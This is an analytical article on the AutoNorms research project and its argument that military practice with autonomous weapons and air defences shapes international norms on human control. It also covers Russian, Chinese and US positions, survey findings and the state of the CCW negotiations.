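# AutoNorms: how the use of autonomous weapons shapes international norms

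## The project and its argument that practice makes norms

AutoNorms was a research project on autonomous weapons and the international norms that govern the use of force. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, led it at the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies in Odense. The Asser Institute's announcement of a talk she gave, *DILEMA Lecture by Dr Ingvild Bode*, dates the project from August 2020 to July 2025. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, paid for it with a Starting Grant, which *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) puts at €1,499,759. The other core team members were Hendrik Huelss, Anna Nadibaidze, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and, for the first two years only, Tom Watts.

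The project planned to study norms as they formed in four settings at once, which CORDIS's *The role of AI in warfare*, the grant's entry in the EU's research database, lists as military, transnational political, dual-use and popular imagination. At the launch, Bode explained the choice in *Weaponised artificial intelligence and use of force norms*: armed forces develop and field the weapons, diplomats and campaigners argue about them at the UN, civilian work on technologies such as self-driving cars may supply technology that armies can use, and fiction and news images shape what people expect of robots. The team followed these settings in the United States, China, Japan and Russia, which Bode chose for their investment in military AI or the strength of their AI and robotics industries. CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the project's report for the period to January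 2025, lists France and India as additions. Because much of what militaries do is never published, Bode planned to combine a database of weapons with interviews, observation of meetings, analysis of images and surveys of public attitudes.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The US definition is similar. The UK for a time also required that the system understand "higher-level intent and direction". *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) observed that this bar was so high that it arguably excluded the systems closer to being built. Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must exercise real judgement over the use of force, beyond approving a machine's output. How much judgement is enough remains unsettled.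 Bode and Huelss cite a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that runs from a person who deliberates about a specific target before attacking to a program that picks the target and gives the person a short time to veto.

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states took up the subject in 2014 and in 2016 created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to discuss it.

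### From doing to approving

Bode and Huelss worked out the core of the argument before the grant began. They criticized how scholars of International Relations usually explain norms. In the best-known account, from the late 1990s, campaigners known as "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard. Critics in the 2000s, including Antje Wiener, replied that states continue to dispute what a norm means after adopting it. Bode and Huelss objected that both accounts begin when somebody speaks up, and that by then armed forces may have spent years developing, testing and using a weapon, and may have settled among themselves the proper way to use it.

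Nina Tannenwald, who studied the taboo on nuclear weapons, had defined a norm as a shared expectation and a standard of right or wrong. Bode and Huelss's argument depends on a wider definition, in which a norm is a standard of appropriateness. An action can be appropriate because it is just, but also because it is efficient or follows orders. They call practical standards of this kind procedural norms, alongside fundamental norms such as human rights. The two can conflict, but they can also agree, as when protecting one's own soldiers is both efficient and, to most publics, right. Wiener had ranked procedures below principles, as ways of carrying them out with little moral content of their own. Bode and Huelss argued instead that a procedure can decide what a principle means in practice. If a rule requires human judgement before an attack, but operators have as little as ten seconds to accept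 or reject a target, as Bode told Ruigrok they sometimes do, the procedure determines what that judgement consists of.

Bode (2023), in *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity*, tried to explain how doing something can lead people to think it appropriate. She distinguished normativity, meaning ideas of justice and of what ought to be, from normality, meaning what seems ordinary because people have collectively and repeatedly done it. In her account, norms contain both. In the case of weapons, engineers might take a task away from the operator because missiles arrive too fast for a person to handle. Trainers would then teach crews the reduced job, crews would do it, and the engineers of the next system would take it as their starting point. No one would at any stage have to defend the claim that less human control is acceptable.

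The argument relies heavily on timing. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, traces weapons with the forerunners of today's AI back to at least the 1960s, when designers wanted ships to have defences that reacted faster than a human crew. The CCW took up the subject about fifty years later. Bode cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that 89 states operate some type of air defence system. Most of the design, training and operation happens out of public view.

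The project concludes that states had a norm on human control before their negotiators could write one. In its account, the norm sets a low standard because it treats a reduced human role in specific decisions to use force as appropriate and normal. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, call the process "silent norm-making". Their evidence comes mainly from the record of air defence systems, and the project later added evidence from loitering munitions, expendable drones that can wait over an area, detect a target and explode into it.

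Written law leaves room for such a norm because no provision of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, specifies that weapons must remain under human control, as Bode (2023) pointed out in *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices*. She locates the requirement in the spirit of that law. More recent political texts mention human oversight but don't specify how much is required, and in her 2025 note, she argues that patterns of use determine the amount. Practice may change how states understand core rules of the law, she argues, or it may make those rules unimportant while their text stays the same.

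The project's claim has grown stronger. In 2018 it was that autonomous weapons "may" shape norms, and by 2025 it was that practices "have long shaped" the norm on human control. The theory changed little over that period, and what the project added was research on existing weapons.

The historical evidence for the claim about timing is mixed. The 2022 book examines four twentieth-century weapons. States regulated or banned submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons only after using them in war, which is consistent with the claim, but they banned blinding lasers before these became fully operational. The chemical case also complicates the claim, because public deliberation overturned what practice had begun to make acceptable. Early use therefore does not always determine the eventual norm, and Bode's argument does not require it to.

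The argument draws on practice theory, science and technology studies, and critical legal scholarship. Practice theory contributes the idea that all institutions consist of patterned action, and science and technology studies the idea that a tool changes the choices open to its users. Critical legal scholars such as Martti Koskenniemi and Ian Hurd contribute the view that the law on the use of force is indeterminate and permits violence as well as restraining it. *Algorithmic Warfare: Taking Stock of a Research Programme*, a 2024 article in *Global Society* by the team's five members, reviewed their wider field. The team's output also extended beyond autonomous weapons. CORDIS's list of the project's publications includes a study of military video games alongside the reports on air defence. By 2025 Bode was applying the argument to decision support systems, software that may propose targets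 but leaves the attack to people.

### Drone strikes and the "unwilling or unable" formula

Bode uses targeted killing, a case from outside autonomous weapons, to show technology and norms changing together. Targeted killing is the deliberate killing of a selected individual who is not in the attacker's custody. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another and allows a state to act alone only in self-defence. But a drone strike on a suspected terrorist often hits a country whose government has not attacked anyone. The "unwilling or unable" formula is meant to get round this by allowing a state to strike in self-defence on another's territory if the government there is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat itself. The United States has used this test when deciding on drone strikes.

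Before September 2001 most states, including the United States, publicly condemned targeted killing, and those that practised it did not say so. Since then several governments have acknowledged practising it, openly or by implication. Bode argues that drones helped cause this change. Drones appeared to offer precision and kept the attacker's own troops out of danger, and the American strikes relied on a large apparatus for collecting and sifting sensor data. The technology had existed for some time before 2001, but the "war on terror" removed some of the social constraints on it, and after that, she argues, its use followed a dynamic of its own. Approval grew mostly on functional grounds, because the strikes seemed to be effective and to put few American lives at risk. Bode and Huelss cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets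 deemed a threat to the country.

Bode does not claim that any of this has become law. Customary international law requires a general practice that states accept as law, and she concedes that these practices are neither uniform nor widespread and that states have not consistently stated their legal beliefs about them. She puts the number of states that regularly carry out targeted killings at seven (her list has eight names), with the United States and Israel well ahead of the rest. Many other states have said nothing. Some lawyers read that silence as consent and others refuse to, while Bode thinks it merely adds to the uncertainty. The new tolerance is also limited to the killing of suspected terrorists and other non-state actors, as the controversy over the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020 showed.

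She claims that a "contested area" has opened. She distinguishes an international legal order, made up of treaties, resolutions and established custom, from a wider normative order that also includes interpretations and unspoken understandings. Where the two no longer match, a government that wants to use force has more justifications available, and the law restrains it less.

That is a plausible reading of twenty years of drone warfare, but it only partly supports the argument about autonomous weapons. The "unwilling or unable" formula is a legal argument that governments and lawyers have disputed in public. Bode herself classes targeted killing as a largely deliberative practice and reserves the non-deliberative category for human control. The drone case shows that a weapon can help change what some states find acceptable while the law stays the same, but it doesn't show whether this can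 happen with almost no discussion.

### Is it a norm at all?

People do many things regularly without thinking they ought to, such as queuing at the same junction every morning. The usual sign of a norm is that people who depart from it need an excuse. Bode explains how practices become norms through the idea of functional normativity, which holds that what works in an organisation comes to be seen as what people there ought to do. This is plausible for armed forces, where an officer who slowed an air defence crew down to check every target twice would presumably have to justify the delay.

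But the pressure on that officer might come entirely from the missile. If each state automates because slow defences lose ships, self-interest explains the pattern and the word "norm" adds nothing. Bode and Huelss see this difficulty and suggest, in terms taken from James March and Johan Olsen, that a "logic of consequences" could spill over into a "logic of appropriateness". This is a hypothesis about what people in ministries and on ships believe, so the design of a weapon cannot confirm it. Better evidence would be that engineers or officers consider the short human role proper even when there is time for a longer one.

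Bode and Huelss argue that norms arise within practices, and they reject the view, which scholars have often held, that a norm exists independently of the behaviour it regulates. Their position also makes it harder to explain why a practice continues, because citing the norm is no longer enough. An explanation has to show the intermediate steps, such as a later design team taking an earlier crew's role as its starting point.

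Secrecy complicates the argument that practice makes norms, because Bode defines a norm as an understanding that several parties share, and militaries can't easily share practices they hide. But work hidden from the public need not be hidden from other armed forces. Manufacturers export weapons, and each weapon comes with a set of decisions about what its operator does. For example, Watts noted in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the UK Parliament, that the Phalanx, an American ship-defence gun, protects British naval vessels. Bode and Huelss also expect imitation, because when one military gains an advantage from autonomy, its rivals feel pressed to follow. Exports and imitation may well create a common understanding among allies and customers, but rivals who build similar systems in secret seem to be working in parallel rather than sharing an understanding.

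Secrecy also hampers the researchers. Watts told Parliament that open sources give a general idea of how a system could use autonomy, but that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's role in authorising a strike. Ruigrok describes how the team worked around this through conversations on the margins of UN meetings, comparisons with better-documented civilian technology, and the study of accidents, after which more people spoke up and more reports appeared. Researchers can learn a good deal from these methods about what a system can do and what happened when it failed, but much less about its routine operation, where normality ought to form.

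Jason Highley, a US Navy commander, reviewed the book for Air University Press under the book's own title, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*. He argued that Bode and Huelss poorly demonstrated the connection between military procedure and public law. He wrote that the book uses UN charters and court rulings "as a crutch", probably because public deliberation is the main way implicit norms become explicit. His point has force, because an unspoken norm leaves few traces and is easiest to look for in what states say when asked.

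Highley also objected that the authors "editorialize" by treating procedural norms as less legitimate than negotiated ones, although nothing in their theory implies this. The project can fairly reply that it uses "norm" to describe what participants find appropriate. Bode gave Ruigrok the example of slavery, which was once a norm and is now abhorrent. Bode objects to the norm on human control partly because of how it came about. The 2025 note describes the norm's current shape as the unintended result of many states' choices over decades, and asks policymakers to replace it with an explicit ethical decision. The result may not have been entirely unintended, however. Arsenault (2022), in *Book Review*, highlights the book's observation that some states deliberately promote vague rules, and those states presumably have some idea of what they are protecting.

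It is hard to say what would count against the claim. Counterevidence might include states censuring one another for running air defences in automatic mode, redesigning these systems to give operators more time, or abandoning autonomous weapons on principle. There is some evidence of the last. Bode and Huelss record that the US military cancelled several programmes after considerable investment, and they quote an analyst who found "a cultural disinclination to turn attack decisions over to software algorithms". They accept that some procedural norms therefore work against autonomy, but judge that the overall trend is towards it, without saying how many cancellations would change that judgement.

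Silence is a harder case for the argument. When states say nothing about targeted killing, Bode reads the silence as uncertainty. But when delegates to the GGE ignore the precedent of existing air defence systems, Bode counts this, in the same article, as one of the ways they "positively affirm" the norm. A defender could answer that law requires states to declare what they believe, whereas a social norm does not. Even so, Bode would need something besides silence to tell a delegation that accepts the reduced human role from one that has never thought about it.

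## How the project explains Chinese, Russian and US positions

Governments have sometimes commented on their existing weapons. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) records that American delegates to the GGE have cited two air defence systems, Phalanx and Aegis, as models of appropriate human-machine interaction. This open approval supports the project's argument better than silence does.

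According to CORDIS's summary of the project, Russia's position comes from a pursuit of status, China's reflects the competing views of groups within the country, and the American position draws on stories about AI from popular culture. A simpler explanation for all three positions is that the governments want the weapons.

### Russia and great-power status

Russian delegates have opposed every new measure on autonomous weapons, including a non-binding code of conduct. They argue that existing humanitarian law covers all weapons and that rules for fully autonomous ones are premature because none exist. Anna Nadibaidze traced this position to national identity in a 2022 article that CORDIS lists as *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems*. She collected Russia's written and spoken statements to CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022 and interpreted the passages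 on global rules, human control and technology.

Most analysts had assumed that Russia wanted to compete without restrictions. Nadibaidze found this puzzling because Russia lags behind the United States and China in AI, and a state that expects to lose a race should want to slow the leaders down. Her explanation is that Russian leaders see their country as a great power and want a world with several centres of power, in which the other great powers treat Russia as an equal.

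In Geneva, this appears as suspicion of rules that others write. Russian delegates warned against dividing weapons into "good" and "bad" ones to suit a particular group of states, and insisted that each state decide for itself how to keep humans in control. They had once said the concept of meaningful human control might be useful, but by 2019 they dismissed it as subjective. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the delegation held up the substantive talks and complained that EU restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position".

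Identity explains the tone of all this well, but Russia's position is less puzzling than it looks. A government that is behind its rivals may expect to catch up, or may doubt that they would respect limits nobody can verify. Because the CCW works by consensus, Russia can also refuse with few consequences. Nadibaidze does not dismiss strategic motives or claim that identity caused the position in any linear way. Her limited claim is reasonable for a study of this kind, but it is hard to think of a Russian statement that would count against it. Her advice to campaigners is easier to test. She suggests they emphasize humanitarian arguments less and global stability more, which should appeal to a government that considers itself a guarantor of security.

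Nadibaidze's *Technology in the quest for status* (2024), also on the CORDIS list, examines the gap between Russia's ambition to lead in AI and its actual capabilities. She relates the official story to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. The comparative article gives examples of the gap. Observers thought that Russia made minimal use of AI-enabled systems early in the invasion, but in September 2022 the defence ministry announced a new AI department, whose head claimed that almost all of Russia's "high-precision" weapon models contained AI. Two months earlier, missiles that officials had also called "high-precision" had killed more than 20 civilians in the city of Vinnytsia.

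A government might make boasts like these to gain recognition or to frighten its enemies. Russia has since gained a more practical reason to avoid restrictions, because both sides have used loitering munitions in the war. Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and December 2024, according to the voting record in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Bode described shifting positions to Ruigrok in April 2026, she discussed changes in the American and Chinese positions but none in Russia's. Both explanations predict that Russia's position would stay the same.

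### China's narrow ban

Chinese delegates have spoken in favour of a treaty since 2016, with the protocol on blinding lasers as their precedent. What the treaty would cover depends on a definition that China submitted in 2018. It has five essential features:

- The weapon carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
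- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

This definition excludes any weapon that has an off switch or that cannot learn after it is built. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on it would barely restrict the Chinese armed forces. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported in 2018 that the Chinese delegation wanted to ban only the use of such weapons. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day the delegation explained this position. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems and regulating "acceptable" ones, but a system again had to have a lethal payload and lack human control to count as unacceptable.

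Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, attribute China's ambivalence to competition within the country. They found that people working in the economy, science and technology, defence and diplomacy understand human control and machine autonomy differently, and that these competing understandings pull the official position in different directions.

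China's national plans promote AI as a source of economic power, and Chinese manufacturers offer loitering munitions, such as the CH-901, that can reportedly fly autonomously and locate targets. Civilian regulators, meanwhile, have issued ethical guidelines meant to keep AI under human control. Opinion in the armed forces also varies. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) summarizes two articles from the military newspaper *PLA Daily*. In one, a naval researcher argued that humans would remain integral to unmanned operations, while the other article predicted a move towards command systems with a human on the loop, meaning one who supervises the system and can stop it. Chinese diplomats have worried most about geopolitics, particularly that more advanced states might use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony".

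It is less clear how independent these groups are. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) describes an arms industry of state-owned companies in which Communist Party committees shape strategic priorities. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) found active debate in official, military and academic writing, but also that Chinese actors use ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security. Both accounts could be true, since a government may find disagreement among its institutions convenient. The difference matters to foreign diplomats, who might hope to strengthen one side of a real dispute but could do little about deliberate ambiguity.

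China's position has changed little in its recent statements. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, Chinese delegates still insist that autonomous weapons must remain under meaningful human control and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. China supports a binding agreement only once conditions are mature, which leaves the timing open. Bode told Ruigrok that China had sought more room for manoeuvre as its relations with the United States changed.

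That suggests a competitive motive, and *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2025 policy paper based on Chinese-language scholarship, supports it. Chinese strategists treat the United States as a benchmark and a model, and American success in AI makes them anxious. China also cares about status. The arms control white paper that its State Council Information Office published in November 2025 has a chapter titled "Leading International Security Governance in Emerging Fields". If status matters to China too, it cannot by itself explain why Russia rejects any new rule while China offers a narrow one.

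### American policy and the good Terminator

In *Machine guardians*, another article on the CORDIS list, Watts and Bode compared the stories in the first two *Terminator* films with the papers that the United States submitted to the CCW between 2014 and 2022. In the second film, a Terminator protects its human companions, obeys their orders and uses force with superhuman precision, though people usually mention the films as a warning about killer robots. Watts and Bode found hopeful stories about "machine guardians" in the American papers. US delegates argued that autonomy could reduce harm to civilians, carry out commanders' intentions and make attacks more accurate.

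Sceptics of a ban also use the frightening image of the Terminator. New Paradigms Forum's *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* treats the films' robot assassins as a cliché and blames activists for keeping them in the debate.

The American papers resemble the film, but CORDIS makes a stronger claim, that the US position draws on such narratives. Anyone justifying a new weapon would probably promise protection, obedience and accuracy. Russian delegates similarly argued that machines would avoid operators' errors and help protect civilians. If two governments with such different traditions make the same argument, it more likely comes from a shared interest in the weapons than from a film. The film may still make the argument easier for an audience to believe.

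Huelss's *Transcending the fog of war?* (2024) studies a related promise, that machine vision will give armed forces an awareness of the battlefield that people alone can't achieve. The "fog of war" is the uncertainty of combat. The subtitle refers to an emerging "post-scopic regime"; a scopic regime is an established way of seeing. This promise is closer to weapons policy than the Terminator is, because armed forces already pay for better information about the enemy.

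US policy has also changed more than one would expect from a stable set of stories. In 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but did not ban autonomous weapons. American delegates later explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible. In the early UN talks they were fairly willing to consider critical views. In November 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve American military superiority through technologies such as AI and robotics. As competition with China and Russia came to dominate defence planning, the delegates emphasised the benefits of autonomy more.

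Under the Biden administration the United States became more open to non-binding rules and promoted principles of "responsible AI". By April 2026 Bode saw a turn back towards deregulation and growing pressure on companies that try to limit the military use of their technology. She was presumably thinking of cases like the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. *The information space around military AI is being weaponized against us* called that dispute a flashpoint in the American debate. In an earlier case, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested.

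A change of government is a more obvious cause of the latest reversal than popular culture or the military value of autonomy, neither of which changed enough in those years to explain it. Yet changes of government play only a small part in the project's account of the United States.

### What the public makes of the stories

If stories shape policy, the public should at least be familiar with them. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an online survey that the polling company YouGov ran in December 2022 and January 2023. The survey used representative samples of 508 adults in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. Respondents answered ten questions, half of them in their own words.

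The team adapted four narratives from a catalogue that the researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal compiled from 300 mainly English-language works. In "dominance", AI produces smarter weapons that can attack and protect. In "uprising", a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. "Alienation" is about what it means to be human, and "gratification" is about machines as companions and servants.

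Most respondents knew the four narratives, and dominance was the best known in every country. It had also influenced people's thinking the most, usually followed by uprising. The main exception was Japan, where uprising had little influence and 34 per cent of respondents said none of the narratives had influenced them, compared with 9 per cent in India.

The open answers showed clearer national differences. French respondents feared losing control of AI, while Americans often worried about malicious users and malfunctions. Some Japanese respondents objected to war itself. Indian respondents were the most enthusiastic about military AI. More than a quarter of them named other works, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra-one*. Bode and Shimona Mohan discuss the Indian narratives in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

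Overall, respondents took a somewhat negative view of military AI, knew little about it and mostly supported regulation. Asked whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulation, 57 per cent of Indian respondents and 51 per cent of American respondents said yes, while 51 per cent of Japanese respondents were unsure.

These answers are weak evidence of influence, because people are poor judges of what has shaped their opinions. Bode and colleagues acknowledge that some questions required a lot of introspection, and they make no causal claim. Respondents might also recognize the dominance narrative without having seen any film, because it is so close to a plain description of military technology.

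Even if stories shape public opinion, governments may not follow it. The survey cites polls by Ipsos for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban. In the 2020 poll, 55 per cent of Americans and about 59 per cent of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, while 56 per cent of Indians supported them. Yet the survey lists the United States and India as opponents of new international law and describes Japan as having moved towards the American position, so only India's government was clearly in line with its public.

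### Where the three governments converge

The 2023 comparative article compared each government's weapons development with its conduct at the GGE. Bode and colleagues found that all three were sceptical of regulation, to different degrees, and that each saw AI as important in a period of great-power competition. The three governments also kept their freedom of action in different ways. Russia leaves each state to decide the form of human control, the United States relies on the flexible word "appropriate", and China defines the prohibited weapon so narrowly that the definition excludes existing weapons.

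The authors concluded that agreement within the CCW was unlikely but that international rules were still possible. States could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, which can decide by a two-thirds majority, or set up a separate process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Some government would have to lead, perhaps one from the Global South. China, Russia and the United States would probably not join, but the authors argued that a treaty could still stigmatize the weapons and make them politically damaging to own. They cited the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state was likely to sign.

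This conclusion fits awkwardly with the project's theory that practice makes norms. If the theory is right, the states that build and use the most weapons will go on shaping the norm whether or not they sign. The researchers partly concede this, since they expect new principles to succeed only so far as those principles engage with the norms that practice has already set. They also cite the criticism that the nuclear ban puts no pressure on governments convinced that nuclear weapons are useful.

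In an interview with Radboud University, Qiao-Franco called herself "cautiously optimistic" because no country wants machines to make life-and-death decisions. But the three governments already endorse human control or human judgement in general terms. They disagree with supporters of a treaty about how much human control or judgement a rule should require.

### Military advantage as a rival explanation

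Military advantage may well be the better explanation. The Chinese, Russian and US governments have different identities, institutions and popular cultures, but all three have avoided rules that would restrict their own weapons. A common interest explains this more simply than three separate cultural causes. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely, with states' willingness to accept even non-binding commitments tending to fall as their capacity to deploy autonomous weapons rises.

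The General Assembly votes give this some support. The 2023 resolution passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 one by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Ukraine and five NATO members in eastern Europe (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania) abstained in 2024. None of the six had abstained or voted against a year earlier. Their identities had presumably not changed in that time, but the war in Ukraine gave them good reason to avoid limiting their military options.

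Some votes do not fit this pattern. Mali opposed the first resolution and Belarus opposed both, although neither is a leading developer of autonomous weapons. The United States, which spends the most on the relevant technology, did not oppose either resolution or abstain. Both votes were held under Biden, when the US government was more open to non-binding rules. Alliances and domestic politics therefore matter as well as a state's capacity to build weapons.

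The case for identity as an explanation rests on differences that military advantage does not predict. Russia and China have both had reason to see themselves as behind the United States, yet Russia rejected all new rules while China proposed a ban. Part of this difference is only verbal, because the Chinese ban would prohibit so little. But Russia could have proposed a similar ban while giving up just as little, and it also refused a voluntary code of conduct. If Russia was concerned only with its weapons, it had little reason to refuse the code, unless it feared that the code would later become binding. Nadibaidze's explanation adds most here, because a government that resents rules written by others has a reason to refuse even a harmless one.

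## What the project brought to international talks, and what followed

Bode observed the GGE's debates from 2017 to 2021 and found that delegates rarely examined the weapons their armed forces already had. In 2023, she concluded that delegates ignored the practices behind those weapons, distanced them from the debate or praised them. In her view, each response strengthened the low standard of human control that the practices had set.

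American delegates gave the clearest praise when they cited Phalanx and Aegis as models. Distancing can take two forms. Russian delegates treated autonomous weapons as a future problem, calling rules premature because no fully autonomous weapon existed. According to CORDIS's summary, some states argued that existing weapons were a separate matter because they had human operators. China's 2018 definition also separates existing weapons from autonomous ones, since it covers only weapons that nobody can stop.

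Ignoring existing weapons leaves no statement to quote, but the GGE's mandate comes close to an example because it does not mention them. Under the 2026 agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, delegates were to formulate elements of an instrument on "emerging technologies", with the convention's existing protocols as an example.

The Asser Institute's *Which practices shape norms?* (2021), which announced a lecture by Bode, mentions only two responses, ignoring and, to a more limited extent, praise. She added distancing later, and it fits her conclusion least well. A delegate who says that Phalanx falls outside the debate because a sailor can stop it has compared the weapon with a definition and reached a view. Bode would presumably answer that the sailor's presence proves little if the sailor has ten seconds to decide. That is a good reply,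 but it faults delegates for asking the wrong question about existing weapons, which is less serious than asking none.

The observations are also several years old, although the project still repeated the finding in its report for the period to January 2025. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, sent three researchers to the GGE's September 2025 session, where the debate centred on what characterizes autonomous weapons and what human element their use requires. Bode told Ruigrok in April 2026 that many states had become "very invested" in spelling out criteria for human control. The finding may still hold, because delegates can debate criteria without applying them to the air defences on their own countries' ships. Someone would have to observe the later sessions with that question in mind to find out.

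### From observing the talks to joining them

The researchers also took part in the debate they were studying. Bode regularly speaks at UN meetings and has submitted evidence to parliamentary and UN inquiries, and Watts has submitted evidence to the UK Parliament. Informal conversations with diplomats led to invitations to expert meetings under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear without naming the speaker. Bode's profile at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute (*Ingvild Bode*), lists her as a fellow there and as co-chair in 2023 and 2024 of a research group on AI and autonomy in defence at the standards body of the IEEE, an engineering association.

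Bode had a more formal role in the REAIM process, a series of summits on responsible military AI that produce voluntary commitments. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and she served on it as an expert member. Her 2025 note on human control came out at the commission's meeting in Abu Dhabi. The British Foreign Office paid for the series of notes. The experts chose what to write, and the notes do not represent the views of the whole commission.

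The UN General Assembly opened another route in December 2023, when it passed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons from governments and others. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, plus 33 from civil society groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), summarizes the governments' submissions without settling their disagreements. The Assembly noted the report "with appreciation" in resolution 79/62. A separate resolution, 79/239, invited views on military AI in general, which fits the project's later interest in decision support systems.

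The team also wrote a great deal for a wider audience. According to CORDIS, the two main strands of the research had produced 26 opinion pieces and 18 journal articles by January 2025. The best-known report is probably *Meaning-less Human Control*, which Bode and Watts published in February 2021 with Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns against armed drones. *Air defence systems set problematic precedents* (Bode 2021) summarizes the report's argument that air defence systems set a bad precedent for human control. Bode is also an academic ambassador for Lawful by Design, an initiative of Article 36 Legal, which is named after the treaty provision that obliges states to review whether new weapons are lawful.

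### What the researchers asked for

The most specific requests concern loitering munitions, expendable drones that wait over an area until they find something to attack. In *Loitering munitions*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Bode and Watts (2023) called for legally binding rules on autonomy in weapons. They gave details in a research report the same month, recommending that people directly assess each targeting decision, that rules limit the area and time in which a weapon may operate, and that states keep machine learning out of the targeting functions of loitering munitions.

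The limits on area and time address the risk that a street that was empty at launch will be full of people by the time the munition attacks. The models designed for use against people that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, which presents its recommendations to the Secretary-General, also concludes that a new treaty is needed. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale. Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) sought a treaty that guarantees meaningful human control and "rejects the automation of killing".

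The three sets of demands overlap heavily, and the project's limits on area and duration are close to the ICRC's. They differ mainly on machine learning. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictability, whatever software produces it, while Bode and Watts would prohibit machine learning in one class of weapon. A ban on a technique is easier to word clearly, but inspectors could hardly check it from outside, and it would probably cover weapons already in service. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief that Bode published in January 2025, notes that militaries already use loitering munitions in which AI helps to recognize targets, generally through computer vision.

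The request for direct human assessment is harder to reconcile with the project's research. Bode's main complaint about air defence is that an operator can formally approve a target without being able to judge it. A treaty that required a person to assess every target could endorse that arrangement unless it also specified how much time and information the person must have. If it did, many ship defences in their automatic modes would not comply, and the many states that operate air defence systems would have a strong reason to stay out of the treaty. The ICRC's approach avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't depend as much on one decision by one person.

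By 2025 Bode was asking for something different. In her note for the Global Commission, Bode made four recommendations, and a treaty was not among them:

- Decide what the people in the process are there to achieve, and give each goal to particular people at particular stages of a system's life.
- Map where working with a machine helps people to exercise judgement and where it hinders them.
- Decide openly which balance is acceptable, perhaps with different thresholds for different levels of risk.
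- Plan for the ways people and machines affect each other, using what researchers have learned in other safety-critical fields.

The first is the most useful. Different delegates have wanted a human to take responsibility, correct errors, stop the weapon in an emergency, slow decisions down or protect human dignity. These jobs have different requirements. An officer can take responsibility by signing an order the day before, but correcting a misidentified aircraft requires time and a second source of information. The term "human control" covers both, which may be one reason so many governments can support it.

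The change is probably partly due to the audience, since a government set up the commission to advise on responsible use, and a demand for a ban would fit poorly with that purpose. Bode told Ruigrok in 2026 that she still hoped for binding international law, and that ministries, trainers and manufacturers would have to put any such law into practice anyway.

### How the talks ended in 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the CCW's member states gave the GGE a new three-year mandate to formulate elements of an instrument. GCSP's *Signs of Progress Towards LAWS Regulation* (2024) records that governments disagreed about its meaning as soon as they met under it. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, judged the September 2025 session productive but found that significant differences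 remained, starting with definitions.

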